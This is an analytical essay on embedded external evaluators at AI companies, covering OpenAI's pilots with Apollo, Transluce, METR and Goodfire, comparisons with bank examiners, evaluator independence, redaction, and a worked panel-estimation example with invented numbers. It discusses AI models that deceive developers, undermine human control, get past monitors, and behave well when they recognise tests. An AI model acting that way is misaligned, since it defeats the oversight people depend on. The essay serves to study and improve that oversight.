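Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees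 tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Its staff can read models' raw written reasoning and examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. But they cannot publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI had to approve each member of the team. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the team's access is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, and will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

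METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI limited the first phase to that run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

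In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said that OpenAI had promised more than this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but the published terms support his complaint. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

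Letting assessors talk only to approved employees is probably the most damaging limit, because insiders often know about problems that no document records, and assessors are then less likely to hear about them.

### Bank examiners and the law

Amodei compared embedded assessors to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Both work on site, but they don't have the same powers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | US bank examiners |
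|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for being there | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreement | Federal law |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, records and staff | Any records relevant to the examination |
| If the company refuses | They can say so publicly | They can say so publicly | The agency can compel it |
| Power to order changes | None | None | The agency can issue orders, fine the bank and remove executives |
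| Publication | Findings public, with redactions | Findings public, with redactions | Examination reports secret by law |

Lying to a bank examiner is a crime, but an AI company that misled its evaluators would mainly risk embarrassment, unless it broke some other law. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that such monitoring does not work without government force behind it, and that AI evaluators are better compared to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

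Legal powers are not enough either. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses but did not make it fix them in time. Because examination reports are secret, the public learned about most of those warnings only after the failure. The AI agreements are better in that respect, because evaluators can tell people what they found, even though they cannot give a company orders.

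In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed turning some of the voluntary practice into law. Its five principles for legislation on frontier AI include outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. This partly answers Karpf, who had accused Amodei two months earlier of trusting the industry to regulate itself. A legal duty would also make it harder for companies to withdraw access. Anthropic could bypass the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Mythos 5.1 because the testing was voluntary.

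Such a law may take a while. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have called for AI legislation, but the White House may resist it, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

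### Can outsiders judge, and are they really outside?

Some people doubt that outsiders know enough to assess an advanced AI model. Lay people can learn a lot, as the Cambridge board did, but that board could start from federal rules that specialists had already written, and AI has nothing as settled. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has an established way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. That weakens insiders' claims too, because the company's own staff have no such method either.

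Outsiders also need to see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Lay members can judge some of these procedures quite well if they have technical staff who work for the panel, not the company. An independent adviser on influenza would have helped the biosecurity board in the same way.

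The more serious doubt is about independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. It has about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. SE Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR. Anthropic could also end METR's access at any time.

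The point about size is hard to dispute. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's latest assessment of Anthropic included some 15 interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about 11 weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. Pay is also a problem. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator on a nonprofit salary may eventually apply for one.

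METR's record is better than you would expect from these objections. It publicly rejected part of Anthropic's case in May, and it published its original review beside the updated one, so readers could see what it had thought before Anthropic revised its report. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in both May and November. These reviews don't show how either organisation would behave if a finding threatened to delay a profitable model.

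Some of these weaknesses have fairly ordinary remedies. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. A second team from a different professional circle would make shared friendships matter less. Compulsory fees could fund the evaluators, as they fund the federal agency that supervises national banks, so that no company could reward a favorable report or punish a critical one. These remedies would do little about shared outlook, though, since most people able to evaluate advanced models trained in the same small field.

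### What assessors cannot publish

Some findings would help people build weapons, evade monitoring or copy a competitor's methods. Partial publication failed for the bird flu papers because nobody had a way to share the withheld details.

Redaction has worked better for AI, though unevenly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed four companies' internal agents and could state that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR was just as open about Anthropic's heavy redactions to its autumn assessment, but readers had to take much more on trust.

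What a company publishes can also differ significantly from what it shows its evaluators. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out this doubt. A company should be able to redact dangerous facts but not how uncertain it is, because disclosing its uncertainty is unlikely to help a weapon-maker or a rival very much.

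Somebody outside the company being assessed should read the unredacted report. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than having no such reader, but the committee is hardly independent of OpenAI. A government office with security clearance would be a better choice. Publication delays should also have a fixed limit. Researchers who find flaws in software commonly give the maker 90 days to fix them before publishing, and a similar deadline would give an AI company time to repair a fault without letting it withhold the report indefinitely.

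### A worked example: two groups and one file

Broad panels may bargain instead of weighing evidence. Members who want a unanimous report look for wording that everyone can accept, which may hide a large disagreement. In 2015, for example, Raymond Pierrehumbert signed the same American report as the geoengineering researchers he criticised. The biosecurity board's 12–6 vote on Ron Fouchier's paper and the minority's explanation were much more informative.

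A panel can avoid bargaining by dropping the requirement to agree. Suppose a company plans to release a new model. An independent organiser recruits five practitioners from other AI companies and universities, and five outsiders, such as an accident investigator, a bank's security chief and a public health specialist. Both groups receive the same file, which embedded assessors have checked for omissions. The organiser also gives the outsiders a technical adviser.

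The organiser asks for the chance that the model, acting without permission, causes more than $100 million of damage within a year. Because few people can estimate that directly, the organiser splits it into three steps. The model must attempt a serious unauthorised action, the company's monitoring must fail to stop it, and the damage must exceed $100 million. Everyone privately writes down a probability for each step. The groups then meet, question each other and write down their probabilities again.

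All the numbers here are invented. The table gives each group's median answer at each step, and multiplies the three to get the overall risk. (A real exercise should multiply each person's own answers first, because the product of medians can differ from the median of the products.)

| Step | Practitioners, before | Outsiders, before | Practitioners, after | Outsiders, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
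| The model attempts the action | 20% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Monitoring fails to stop it | 10% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Damage exceeds $100 million | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Overall risk | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The outsiders' first estimate was ten times the practitioners'. At the meeting, the practitioners explained that the model could not reach payment systems, and the outsiders halved their figure for severe damage. The accident investigator pointed out that the company had tested its monitor only against simple tricks, and the practitioners doubled their figure for the monitor's failure. After these changes, the outsiders' estimate was still two and a half times the practitioners'.

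A consensus statement would probably have called the risk "low", and all ten members could have signed it. The published numbers are much more informative. They show that the two groups nearly agree about how the model will behave and fully agree about the damage, so most of the remaining dispute is about the monitor.

The individual answers may be useful too. Suppose the five practitioners first put the chance of monitoring failure at 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 40%, and the one who answered 40% was the only one who had run such a monitor. Reporting only the median, 10%, would leave out that person's answer. A reader who knows about MacKenzie's certainty trough might trust it more than the other four.

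The company can also use these estimates to choose its next experiment. Suppose it had promised not to release a model with a risk above 0.3%. The practitioners' final estimate is below that limit and the outsiders' is above it. To settle the decision without a compromise between the groups, the company could hire a skilled team to try to get past the monitor in many different ways. If 20% of the attempts succeeded and both groups adopted that figure, their estimates would be 0.2% and 0.25%, and both groups would allow the release. If 40% succeeded, the estimates would be 0.4% and 0.5%, and both groups would oppose it.

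With five people in each group, some of the difference could be luck, so the written reasons deserve more attention than the exact figures. Both groups could also be wrong in the same way, particularly if something was missing from the file or the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. People may have little evidence for a number such as 0.2%, but they would be relying on the same guess if they wrote "low".
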